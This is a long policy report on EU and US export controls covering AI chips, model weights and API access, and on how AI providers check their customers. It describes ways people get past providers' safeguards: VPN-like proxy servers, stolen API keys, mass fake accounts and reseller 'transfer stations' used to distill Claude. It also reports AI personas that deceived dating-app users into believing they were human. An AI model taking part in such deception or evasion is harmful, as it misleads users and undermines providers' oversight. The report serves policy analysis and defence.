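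Before November 2025, the EU list could already cover some AI servers, but only by accident. Entry 4A003 covers computers with an "adjusted peak performance" above 70, a measure that counts only calculations with numbers of 64 bits or more. Such calculations matter in weather forecasting and physics, but AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer. A server with eight H100s performs roughly 270 trillion 64-bit operations per second, enough to exceed the limit if the chips share memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s is far better at AI work but performs only about 10 trillion, so the old entry would not have covered it.

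The Commission changed the list again in Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288, which took effect on November 20, 2026, a day after BIS's rule on rented chips. AEB reports that the regulation expanded the list of chips in 3A501. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes the additions as advanced computing chips and electronic assemblies, including chips with one or more digital processing units. The 6,000 threshold comes from the 2025 list, so exporters need to check the current text before relying on that threshold for a chip that scores lower.

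### The 500 series and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The last three digits of an entry in the EU list, such as the 501 in 3A501, show where the control comes from. Controls numbered below 100 come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items. Those from 101 come from a similar group for missiles, those from 201 from one for nuclear goods, and so on. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the 500 series is the EU's first series for items on which these groups had not agreed.

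The EU needed the series because the Wassenaar Arrangement decides by consensus and Russia is a member. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, an article by the law firm Akin, describes how Russia has used its veto since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Several EU countries, including the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy, responded with their own controls. Akin warns that such national measures can leave the single market with inconsistent rules. A French company might need an authorization to export a quantum computer that a competitor in another EU country could export freely.

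The Commission has limited power to change Annex I, but it can update the list to match commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international groups. On May 23, 2025, the member states informed the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement." According to the memorandum accompanying the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), the Arrangement had not yet added some of these to its own list.

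An exporter could object that a control the Arrangement never adopted is not a commitment under it. The Commission can reply that the regulation refers to what the member states have accepted, not to what the Arrangement has published. That reply fits the regulation's wording. Because all 27 governments support the series, a company is more likely than a member state to bring a challenge.

The series covers much more than AI chips:

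- quantum computers with at least 34 working qubits, if their error rate is low enough, and all those with 2,000 or more
- machines that etch, deposit and print the layers of advanced chips
- cooling systems that operate close to absolute zero
- technology for making chips with gate-all-around transistors, the most modern type

The Commission numbered the new paragraphs so that they could later move into the Wassenaar list. 3A501.a begins at paragraph 15 because the ordinary chip entry, 3A001.a, ends at 14. Until Russia's position changes, each country outside the EU has to adopt the same controls on its own, and the thresholds can differ. The American threshold, for example, is 4,800, and the European one is 6,000.

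### Whether the list covers model weights

No entry in Annex I names model weights. An entry could still cover them under the general terms "software" or "technology", but they fit neither definition well.

Annex I defines software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute or that can be converted into such a form. Weights are numbers that a program reads, so on this view the code that runs a model is software and the weights are its data. One objection is that an engineer can build the weights into an executable file without changing what they do. Annex I defines technology as specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods. Its examples of technical data include "models," but as in the US regulations, the word probably does not refer to AI.

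The choice between the two would matter more if a listed entry applied. The most obvious candidate is 4E001, which covers technology for the use of listed computers, including AI servers. A model runs on such a server, but the General Technology Note limits the control to technology "required" for the computer. Annex I defines this as only the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Weights do not make the server faster, so they are not "required" in this sense.

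Two kinds of specialized model come closer to a listed entry.

Entry 4D004 covers software specially designed or modified to generate, control or deliver "intrusion software," which gets around a computer's defenses. A general-purpose model that can find software flaws is not specially designed for this. If an EU company fine-tunes a model to write working exploits and packages it with tools to deliver them, the package probably falls under 4D004. A related entry covers technology for developing intrusion software, with exceptions similar to the American ones.

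The other kind is a model trained on unpublished technology that is itself controlled. Suppose a chipmaker in Dresden fine-tunes a model on its unpublished recipes for making gate-all-around transistors, which entry 3E505 covers. If the model can reproduce the recipes, sending its weights to a factory in Malaysia arguably exports the recipes too. The control would apply because the weights contain the recipes, so a model of any size could fall under it.

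Publication usually removes even these controls. Under the General Software Note and the General Technology Note, Annex I does not cover software or technology "in the public domain," meaning available without restrictions on further sharing. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. A French laboratory that posts weights for anyone to download and share therefore needs no authorization, whatever the model can do. A laboratory that sends the files only to partners who promise to keep them secret cannot rely on the notes.

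The software note also exempts programs that shops sell to the public without restriction, provided the buyer can install them without much help. This could cover a boxed desktop assistant that includes a small model, but it does not cover model weights that a company sells through individually negotiated deals.

### The AI Act's threshold

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. This rule is not an export control, though readers sometimes mistake it for one. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in ECCN 4E091, the former US export-control entry for model weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, exceeds the EU threshold but would have been below the US one.

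The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. The AI Act does not require permission to send the weights abroad. A company in Paris could train a model with 10^26 operations and send the weights to a bank in São Paulo without an export authorization, as long as none of the catch-all controls applied. If the company never offered the model in the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would probably not apply either.

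The AI Act does more than 4E091 did against the theft of weights that a developer stores domestically, because its duty to protect a model applies whether or not the model is exported.

### Whether API access is an export

The regulation's definition of an export includes sending software or technology out of the EU by any electronic means, as well as "making available in an electronic form such software and technology" to people outside the EU. The exporter can be whoever decides to send the software or technology or make it available. An engineer in Turin who gives a colleague in Tunis access to a folder of controlled designs has therefore exported them, even though the folder stays on a server in Turin.

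Nationality matters less in the EU than in the United States because the EU has no general deemed export rule. The colleague could usually read the same designs while working in Turin. The regulation would provide little basis for a measure like the June 2026 order to Anthropic, which covered foreign employees inside the United States.

"Making available" is broader than a "release" under US rules, because BIS does not count theoretical access. Germany's licensing authority, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA), has generally taken the view that the possibility of access from outside the EU is enough, even if no one opens the file. The regulation also has no exception for encrypted data like the one in the EAR. In recital 11, the European Union recognized that this could burden companies that use the cloud, and called for general licenses or harmonized interpretations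 for such transmissions. But recitals are not binding, and national authorities decide individual cases.

These positions mainly concern people who can open or copy a file. An API customer can do neither with the model.

The argument that nothing becomes available to such a customer is strong, but it would let a company avoid the control by hosting its software at home. If the company in Milan hosted its hacking package and let a foreign police force use it through a browser, the police could break into just as many phones as if they had received the software. An authority would have good reason to find that the company had made the software available. The phrase "in an electronic form" could support that reading, though it fits a download better.

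Whether a prompt from abroad counts as an export of the model matters much less for an ordinary AI provider in the EU than in the United States. Even if every such prompt did, the provider would not need an authorization under Annex I, because the model is not a listed item.

The model's answers can still be controlled exports. If the Dresden chipmaker's model gives a user in Penang an unpublished recipe, the chipmaker has sent controlled technology out of the EU, just as if an employee had emailed it.

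The wording of the Russia sanctions supports a narrow reading of the Dual-Use Regulation, in which selling API access is not a controlled export. To stop companies in Russia from using hosted models, the EU wrote a ban on access to models, which it would hardly have needed if API sales were already controlled. This argument isn't conclusive, because the sanctions also cover models that no export control list mentions, and the Dual-Use Regulation dates from 2021, before hosted models were common.

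### The catch-all in Article 4

Article 4 extends the regulation to items that are not on the list. An exporter needs an authorization if the national authority informs it that an item is or may be intended for:

- weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can deliver them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported without permission

If the exporter itself knows of such a use, it must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorization.

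Model weights can fall under this article if they count as software or technology. Suppose a Danish company has trained a model that recognizes vehicles in aerial images, and a buyer in Myanmar wants to build the private weights into a military drone. Because Myanmar is under an EU arms embargo and the drone is a military item, the company has to notify the authority if it knows about the intended use.

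China is a harder case because the EU's arms embargo on it arguably does not count under the regulation. The regulation counts only embargoes that the Council of the EU, the UN Security Council or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe has adopted in a legally specified form, and the embargo on China comes from a political declaration by heads of government in 1989. On that reading, Article 4 would cover weights for a Chinese missile program but not for a Chinese tank. The US rules are much stricter, because they put China in Country Group D:5 and have special controls for its military users.

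Member states can lower the level of knowledge at which exporters must apply for authorization. In a May 2026 notice of national measures, the European Union (2026) recorded that exporters in Flanders and Wallonia need an authorization if they have "grounds for suspecting" one of the uses in Article 4. A Flemish company may therefore have to apply when a company in a country without this extension could export until it learned more.

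Article 4 covers exports of items, so before applying it to API access, an authority would have to show that hosted use makes the model available. The provider could face more legal risk if it also supplied something the customer could keep, such as a fine-tuned model or a private software package.

### Surveillance and technical assistance

Article 5 is a separate catch-all for unlisted cyber-surveillance items, which are items specially designed to monitor people covertly by extracting, collecting or analyzing data from information and telecommunications systems. The exporter needs an authorization if the authority informs it that the items may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that discovers such a use through its own checks must notify the authority.

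Under the Commission's October 2024 guidelines, facial and emotion recognition software that analyzes stored video can count as a cyber-surveillance item, but only if its maker specially designed it for covert surveillance. Facial and emotion recognition software does not count automatically, because people also use it for harmless purposes such as logging in.

That condition excludes a general chatbot, even if a secret police force uses it to summarize intercepted messages, but it may not exclude a product that a company in Prague builds on the same model to transcribe tapped calls, identify the speakers and map their contacts. Some such tools are already on the list. Entry 5A001.j covers certain systems that search a national internet network's traffic for named individuals and map their relationships. Article 5 matters for tools that such entries don't cover, perhaps because they work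 on recordings instead of live traffic.

As with Article 4, a company that only hosts the product can argue that it exports nothing. That argument would be hard to reconcile with the purpose of this article, since running the software in the EU does not make the people under surveillance any safer.

Article 8 fits API access better because it covers technical assistance, which is a service. The regulation defines such assistance as technical support related to repair, development, manufacture, testing, maintenance or any other technical service. It includes instruction and advice, and the provider can give it electronically without any item leaving the EU.

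If a consultant in Lyon knew that an engineer in Iran wanted advice on calibrating a listed machine tool to make missile parts, the consultant would have to notify the French authority before giving it. The same duty should probably apply to a company if the engineer instead asks its model, hosted in France, for that advice.

Article 8 covers assistance to very few API customers. The assistance must relate to an item in Annex I and to one of the uses in Article 4, and the provider must know of that use or have heard about it from the authority. The article also exempts information in the public domain, which covers much of what a model can explain, and assistance to partners such as the United States and Japan. Member states may extend the article to items not listed in Annex I.

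No employee reads most conversations, so it is unclear whether a provider "knows" what a customer typed into an automated service. But many providers scan conversations for signs of weapons work. Once such a system has flagged the Iranian engineer and an employee has reviewed the account, the provider can no longer claim it was unaware. Better monitoring may therefore create duties that a less careful provider avoids, although the careful provider can also end the assistance by closing the account.

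### National lists

Article 9 lets an individual member state control items not listed in Annex I for reasons of public security, including the prevention of terrorism, or human rights. The Commission publishes a compilation of the national lists, most recently in July 2026, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026). Unless an entry states otherwise, it applies to exports to every destination outside the EU.

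Article 10 lets other countries use such a list. Suppose Spain listed the weights of models that are good at designing pathogens. A company in Lisbon could still export similar weights without an authorization until the Portuguese authority informed it that they might be intended for a use that threatened public security or human rights. The authority could then require an authorization based on the Spanish list.

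National lists have so far mainly covered hardware such as quantum computers and chipmaking machines. A government could control weights faster through its national list than through Annex I, because it does not need the agreement of the other 26 member states. Controlling API access this way would be harder, since Article 9 refers to exports of items, which raises the same question about hosted use.

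The European Commission is consulting the public for an overall evaluation of the regulation (*Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence*). A clear rule on hosted software would be a sensible topic for the consultation, since "making available" is open to very different readings.

### US rules for chips in European data centers

A company in the EU that complies with these rules may still need a US license. Nvidia's advanced chips remain subject to the EAR after they arrive in Europe, so the US rules on reexports and in-country transfers apply to sales within the EU.

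EU controls depend on whether a chip leaves the EU and how the recipient will use it, while US controls also depend on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. The table assumes that no party is under sanctions or on the Entity List and that nobody plans a forbidden use.

| Transaction | EU authorization | US license |
|---|---|---|
| A Dutch reseller sells H100s to a German company | Not needed | Generally not needed |
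| The reseller sells them to a Beijing company's German subsidiary | Not needed | Needed |
| The reseller sells them to a Swiss bank | EU001 is available | Generally not needed |
| The reseller sells them to a local company in Dubai | Needed | Needed |
| A Swedish operator plans to rent 1,000 newly bought H100s to a Beijing company | Not needed | Needed to supply the chips |
| A French company sends private weights to the Dubai company | Generally not needed | Generally not needed |

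In the second row, the chips stay within the single market, so EU authorities have no reason to review the sale. In the fifth row, the November BIS rule on rented computing power applies even though the Chinese company never receives the chips, and even if the Swedish operator's supplier is European.

The last row reflects BIS's deletion of 4E091.

European companies cannot use the EU's Blocking Statute to refuse compliance with the US chip rules, because it covers only certain US measures on Cuba and Iran. A Swedish court would not enforce a BIS license requirement. BIS's leverage comes from its power to cut off an operator's supplies.

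The EU has objected to this reach. On November 30, Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported that the EU had told the US not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe. The objection does not release European operators from the EAR, so an operator in Stockholm may still ask an AI company about its Chinese-owned customers, even though the Dual-Use Regulation gives it no reason to.

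## How providers identify their customers

A provider must know who its customers are to refuse a blocked company or to tell a data center operator which customers are Chinese-owned. OFAC can penalize a provider that unknowingly serves a customer it is barred from serving, but the provider mostly decides how to check. No general US or EU rule appears to prescribe identity checks for API customers. The United States came closest in January 2024, when it proposed requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

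### The proposed rule for cloud companies

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that US companies renting out computing infrastructure should verify the identity of their foreign customers. The agency worried about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new servers before investigators can trace them. It also worried that hackers could rent enough computing power to train AI models that help with cyberattacks.

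The proposal had four main parts:

- **Identity checks.** Each company would need a written program for verifying foreign customers. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* notes that this included confirming beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own a customer.
- **Resellers.** US companies would have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified customers too.
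- **Training reports.** Companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.
- **Special measures.** The Secretary of Commerce could restrict the accounts of particular foreigners, or of people in a country from which many attackers operate.

A company could get an exemption from the identity checks by showing it had a good program for deterring abuse. An article on Mondaq says companies would have had a year to set up their checks once the rule was final.

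Ordinary API access would probably have fallen outside the rule. The 2021 executive order behind it covers services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined." Someone who rents a server can install any program, but an API customer uses the provider's model. A French AI company training a large model on rented servers in Virginia, for example, would have had to prove its identity, and the servers' owner might have had to report the training.

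The rule has been proposed but not enacted, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and BIS does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports and the reseller checks. The identity checks were called for by the 2021 order, and the president extended the national emergency on which that order rests in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). BIS could therefore still issue the part of the rule that requires identity checks.

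### Customer checks in chip licenses

Some data centers in China must check their customers under the January 2026 US rule on H200s and similar chips. The law firm Baker McKenzie summarizes this as a duty to run "rigorous" customer checks, but BIS does not specify which documents the chip buyer should collect.

The exporter must submit a list of remote users that includes any customer located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. A cloud company in Shenzhen would have to name nearly all its customers, because most of them are in China.

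Another condition comes closer to regulating API access. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give forbidden parties remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. For example, if the Shenzhen company trains a chatbot on licensed H200s, it may not let a company on the Entity List use that chatbot, even over an API. BIS has published no equivalent condition for an American provider that hosts its model in the United States.

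### What each check catches and misses

A provider usually checks a customer's location first, using the IP address, which normally shows the country and often the region. This check is inexpensive and stops most people who connect openly from Tehran or Sevastopol, but it misses people who connect through a server somewhere else. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a bird flu researcher who used Claude from an unsupported region through rented servers in the United States. An IP address also does not show who owns the customer.

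Payment details provide a second clue. A customer who claims to be in Armenia but pays with a card from a Russian bank deserves a closer look. This check fails if the card is stolen. A thief can avoid every sign-up check by stealing an API key, the secret code that links requests to a customer's account. Anthropic reports that hackers used one stolen key for about three weeks.

The provider can also compare names with the OFAC, BIS and EU lists. Its software has to allow for different spellings, since the Russian name Юрий can appear as Yuri, Yury or Iurii. Looser matching finds more listed people but also flags more innocent people with similar names. A date of birth or company registration number settles many of these cases. Name matching does not find unlisted companies that listed parties own.

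To identify customers that are restricted because of their owners, the provider has to ask who owns each customer and compare the answer with company registers. Forms often ask only about owners with at least 25 percent, a threshold common in banking. If three blocked businessmen each own 17 percent of a company, none of them has to appear on such a form, but together they own 51 percent and OFAC treats the company as blocked. The same gap would matter for the Entity List if the Affiliates Rule returned. Ownership can also change after the customer signs up.

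Asking customers about their intended use helps providers comply with rules that depend on it, such as the US limits on IT services for Russia. A dishonest customer can describe a harmless use, but the answer still gives the provider a record to compare with later activity. If a company that signed up for translation later asks for missile calculations, the provider has a reason to investigate.

Monitoring after sign-up can reveal what customers do. It works well against groups of accounts that behave alike, but a single conversation may reveal very little. Anthropic found a network of dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. Users thought they were talking to humans, but the instructions given to the model looked like ordinary roleplay. Some business customers also have agreements that prevent the provider from storing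 their prompts, which leaves less to examine later.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen mostly flags lawful customers if few accounts are prohibited. Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which it may not serve. Its screen catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

- Correct alarms: 1,000 × 90% = 900
- False alarms: 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

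Only about 8 percent of the 10,890 alarms are correct. If the provider automatically closed every flagged account, it would lose 11 lawful customers for each prohibited one and still serve 100 prohibited customers. Having employees spend 15 minutes reviewing each alarm would take more than 2,700 hours.

The provider can run a second check on the flagged accounts or screen a smaller group in which prohibited customers are more common. In the table, each check has the same error rates, and the errors of the two checks are assumed to be unrelated.

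| Method | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct | Prohibited accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all 1,000,000 accounts | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| A second check on the flagged accounts | 810 | About 100 | 89% | 190 |
| One check on 10,000 accounts, 500 of them prohibited | 450 | 95 | 83% | 50 |

In the table, the second check removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more prohibited customers through. It would remove fewer false alarms in practice, because the same lawful customer can trigger both checks. For example, an Iranian-born engineer in Toronto might share a name with a sanctioned official and also log in while visiting family in Tehran.

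As the last row shows, a provider that reserves its most demanding checks for riskier accounts or stronger models bothers fewer lawful customers, but it has to guess correctly which accounts or models prohibited customers will use.

### Passports and selfies

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for identity documents in selected cases rather than from every customer.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that organizations using its API could verify their identity to get access to its most advanced models, according to Singh's *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes the current process, in which OpenAI may verify the business, a person or both. For a business, it can ask for the legal name, address, registration number, official documents and intended use, and may compare them with official records. A person shows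 a physical government ID and, if asked, takes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization, which makes it harder to open many accounts with the same ID.

OpenAI says its staff cannot manually override a result, and it gives no details about individual decisions. A customer that fails keeps its existing access, so a mistaken failure may block it from a new model but not from its account.

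OpenAI has stricter requirements for Daybreak Access, its program for trusted cybersecurity users. According to another OpenAI help page, individuals may need to verify their identity, add extra account security and use hardware security keys, which are small devices used to log in. The keys make an approved account harder to steal, which an ID check alone would not do.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks, which require a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Organizations also give their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, runs the process. Anthropic says it is introducing verification for "a few use cases," including certain capabilities and routine checks of its platform. Customers who fail can try again or contact Anthropic.

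Google sells its Gemini models partly through its cloud business, where paying customers need a billing account. Google can ask for identity documents when it verifies payment details. These checks help identify the paying customer, who may not be the one using the model.

These checks are best at stopping one person from posing as many. They are weaker at applying export rules, because a passport does not show who owns the holder's employer. A French citizen who works for a Beijing company's Paris subsidiary can pass an ID check. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to exclude foreigners other than US permanent residents. The ID checks would not have let it do so, because both companies accept driver's licenses, which usually do not show citizenship or residence status.

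### Copying models through false accounts

Several American companies say that Chinese laboratories have used fake accounts to train models on the outputs of American models. Anthropic does not sell to Chinese companies or their foreign subsidiaries, so these cases show how well its customer checks work.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic said it had traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. It caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

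Google also reported an attack on Gemini that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek and other Chinese companies in a February memo to a House committee. Mahmood cited the memo in testimony to that committee.

*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators of 25,000 fake accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges, which it attributed to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* gives figures for five of them. The figures cover different periods, so the last column gives each figure per day.

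| Laboratory | Exchanges claimed | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July | About 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July | About 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 23 million | May to July | About 250,000 |
| Zhipu | More than 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | About 20,000 |

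On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA publicly accused six companies of trying to steal US AI models' secrets, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu (under its newer name, Z.AI). Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies put the total at billions of tokens since 2024. The agencies also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the activity, according to the Associated Press (2026).

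China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said the United States was politicizing a normal technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry had answered similar accusations against Moonshot in July. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation of that answer, notes in its introduction that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that distillation is common in both countries.

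The three laboratories had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not answered questions from the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June accusations, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quotes a Chinese industry expert who says that Anthropic wants to protect its monopoly.

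Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations, and outsiders cannot inspect the account data behind them. The exact counts also depend on judgment, because resellers mix a laboratory's requests with those of other customers. But Anthropic describes evidence including IP addresses, account data and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. The agencies' advisory also covers models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The ministry argues that distillation is common, but that does not rebut the accusation about false accounts, since a laboratory can distill its own models without them.

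Ordinary checks miss such campaigns partly because the average account does not stand out. The February figures work out at about 670 exchanges per account and the June figures at about 1,160. A busy programmer could easily reach either, so a limit on each account would not have stopped the copying without also affecting lawful customers. Investigators have to find what the accounts have in common. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing.

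Anthropic has also tried to make its models' answers less useful for copying. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that early results showed distillers could collect 90 to 99 percent less data, and that its filters blocked harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 percent of cases. At a rate just under 0.1 percent, the filters would still block almost 100,000 of every 100 million harmless requests.

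### Resellers and cloud marketplaces

Many of the false accounts belonged to resellers rather than to the laboratories. These services, known as "transfer stations," open accounts in bulk and sell access to people the provider would refuse. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each one the company banned.

Identifying an account holder can be almost useless if the account holder is a reseller. Anthropic describes an account that sent tens of thousands of messages in a few days for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer spent about an hour writing a grant application for a state-linked laboratory's research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Checking the account holder's passport would not have revealed this customer.

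Anthropic reports that some resellers also save their customers' conversations without telling them and sell the transcripts. A laboratory that buys these transcripts can train on Claude's answers without opening an account, so no check Anthropic runs on its customers would identify the laboratory.

Lawful intermediaries create a milder version of the problem. Large cloud companies sell other developers' models in their marketplaces and usually hold the customer's contract and payment details, so the developer depends on their checks. A customer banned by the developer may try again through a marketplace, and the reseller networks that Anthropic describes spread their requests across marketplaces and the developer's own API. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that federal agencies describe similar systems, which route requests across different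 accounts and platforms.

Developers can narrow the gap by sharing warning signs with cloud companies, as Anthropic says it does, and by requiring resellers to check their own customers. The 2024 proposal would have made these checks compulsory for foreign resellers of US cloud infrastructure. Without such a rule, developers have to rely on their contracts, which do not bind resellers that sign up under false names.

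### The privacy objection

Stricter checks require companies to collect more passports, selfies and ownership records, mostly from people who have done nothing wrong. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the proposed cloud rule would create new privacy risks and make US cloud companies less competitive. The industry group i2Coalition (2024) also warned of harm to users who value the privacy of their data. When the Commerce Department asked for early comments in 2021, some respondents doubted that identity checks would achieve much, saying that attackers were skilled enough to avoid them.

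BIS replied that it had tried to make the proposal consistent with privacy law, including the EU's. Anthropic addresses the privacy objection in its own checks by limiting how identity data is stored, used and shared. Persona holds the IDs and selfies. Anthropic says it can view them, for example to review an appeal, but does not copy them to its own systems. It also says it does not train models on identity data and shares it only with its fraud prevention partners or when the law requires.

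These limits address the risk that a provider will use passports for marketing or training. They offer less protection against hackers, who have reason to target a company that holds IDs for many clients, or against governments that lawfully demand the records. Government demands matter most to people such as journalists who use a model to work on stories about their own government.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, favored exploring programs that deter abuse as an alternative to identifying every customer. Such programs could spare lawful customers from handing over passports, but they also intrude on privacy. To look for abuse, an AI provider has to analyze what customers do with the model and sometimes read their conversations, which may reveal more about a person than a passport does.

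## Which countries and customers AI providers serve

The law determines only some of a provider's decisions about which customers to accept. OpenAI refuses companies in mainland China, while Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to Chinese companies under the same US law.

### The published country lists

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish lists of the places they serve. OpenAI says it does not publish a separate list of unsupported countries, so any place missing from its list is unsupported. The lists do not include reasons for omissions, but comparing them with the law shows which places a company chose to leave out.

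The table shows OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* as of May 11, 2026, Google's Gemini API list as of June 12, and Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* as of April 17. Anthropic's list is for the Claude app, not the API. The last column assumes a private customer who is on no sanctions list and plans no forbidden use.

| Place | OpenAI API | Gemini API | Claude app | Must a US provider refuse? |
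|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Hong Kong | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |
| Russia | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | For some IT services |
| Belarus | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | For some business software |
| Iran | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, with an exception for communications |
| Cuba | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes, with a similar exception |
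| Venezuela | Not listed | Listed | Not listed | No |
| Afghanistan | Listed | Not listed | Not listed | No |

All three companies are subject to the same US law, so where their lists differ, as on Venezuela and Afghanistan, at least one company has made a choice that the law did not require. Anthropic is the most cautious of the three. Its list also omits Ethiopia and Nicaragua, which the other two serve.

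Sanctions explain the omission of Iran and Cuba. They also explain why OpenAI lists Ukraine "with certain exceptions," since the US embargo covers the occupied regions.

For Russia and Belarus, the companies go further than US law requires. The EU ban on AI services binds their Irish subsidiaries, but those subsidiaries may not be the sellers. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 23, 2026, the Irish company serves customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and the American parent serves everyone else. A company in Minsk would therefore buy from the parent, which the EU ban does not normally bind for business it does outside the EU. Still, refusing the whole country is much cheaper than sorting its companies by owner and intended use.

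Google may still sell AI services in places missing from its Gemini API list. It directs people there to Vertex AI, its cloud platform for businesses. This may be why Google could tell the Financial Times in July that its AI services were available in Hong Kong, which is not on the list.

Mistral, a French developer, has to follow EU law first. Its *Partner-served deployment terms* forbid customers from using its products in ways that break trade, sanctions or export control laws, and its *Terms of Service for consumers outside of the European Union* have a similar clause. Mistral must refuse companies established in Russia or Belarus unless an authority permits the sale. EU law does not generally require it to refuse a company in Shanghai or Havana, and the Blocking Statute forbids it from refusing the Havana company just to comply with the US embargo.

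### Mainland China

Under BIS's published position, an American company needs no license to sell ordinary API access to a Chinese company. The exceptions are blocked customers, known weapons or military-intelligence uses, and any order like the one Anthropic received in June.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. If a service could influence public opinion, it needs a security assessment, and the provider must register the service's algorithms. Regulators can block foreign services that do not comply. The measures do not cover companies that use AI internally without offering it to the public.

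Microsoft's policy draws a similar distinction. In October 2024 it stopped selling its Azure OpenAI Service to individual developers in mainland China but kept its business customers there, according to Liu's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*. Feng reports in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* that Microsoft cited "local regulatory requirements."

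Neither country's law therefore appears to stop an American provider from selling a model to a Chinese company for internal use. OpenAI refuses by choice, and has never supported mainland China or Hong Kong. Many developers there used its API anyway until July 2024, when OpenAI began blocking API traffic from unsupported places. It gave little explanation at the time. *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both cite fears of intellectual property theft and harmful use. OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method is from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*.

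Microsoft made no such change. It told the South China Morning Post that eligible customers in Hong Kong would keep their access to OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs outside the city (*Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong*). "As an independent company, OpenAI makes its own decisions," Microsoft added.

Microsoft can set its own policy for China under its partnership with OpenAI. Its largest known Chinese customer is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Constantin reported that in June 2026 ByteDance was on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, mostly on OpenAI's models. Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent were also significant buyers. 凤凰网科技's *微软当起倒爷* (2026) says Microsoft serves its Chinese customers over the internet from a data center in Singapore and sells only to established companies.

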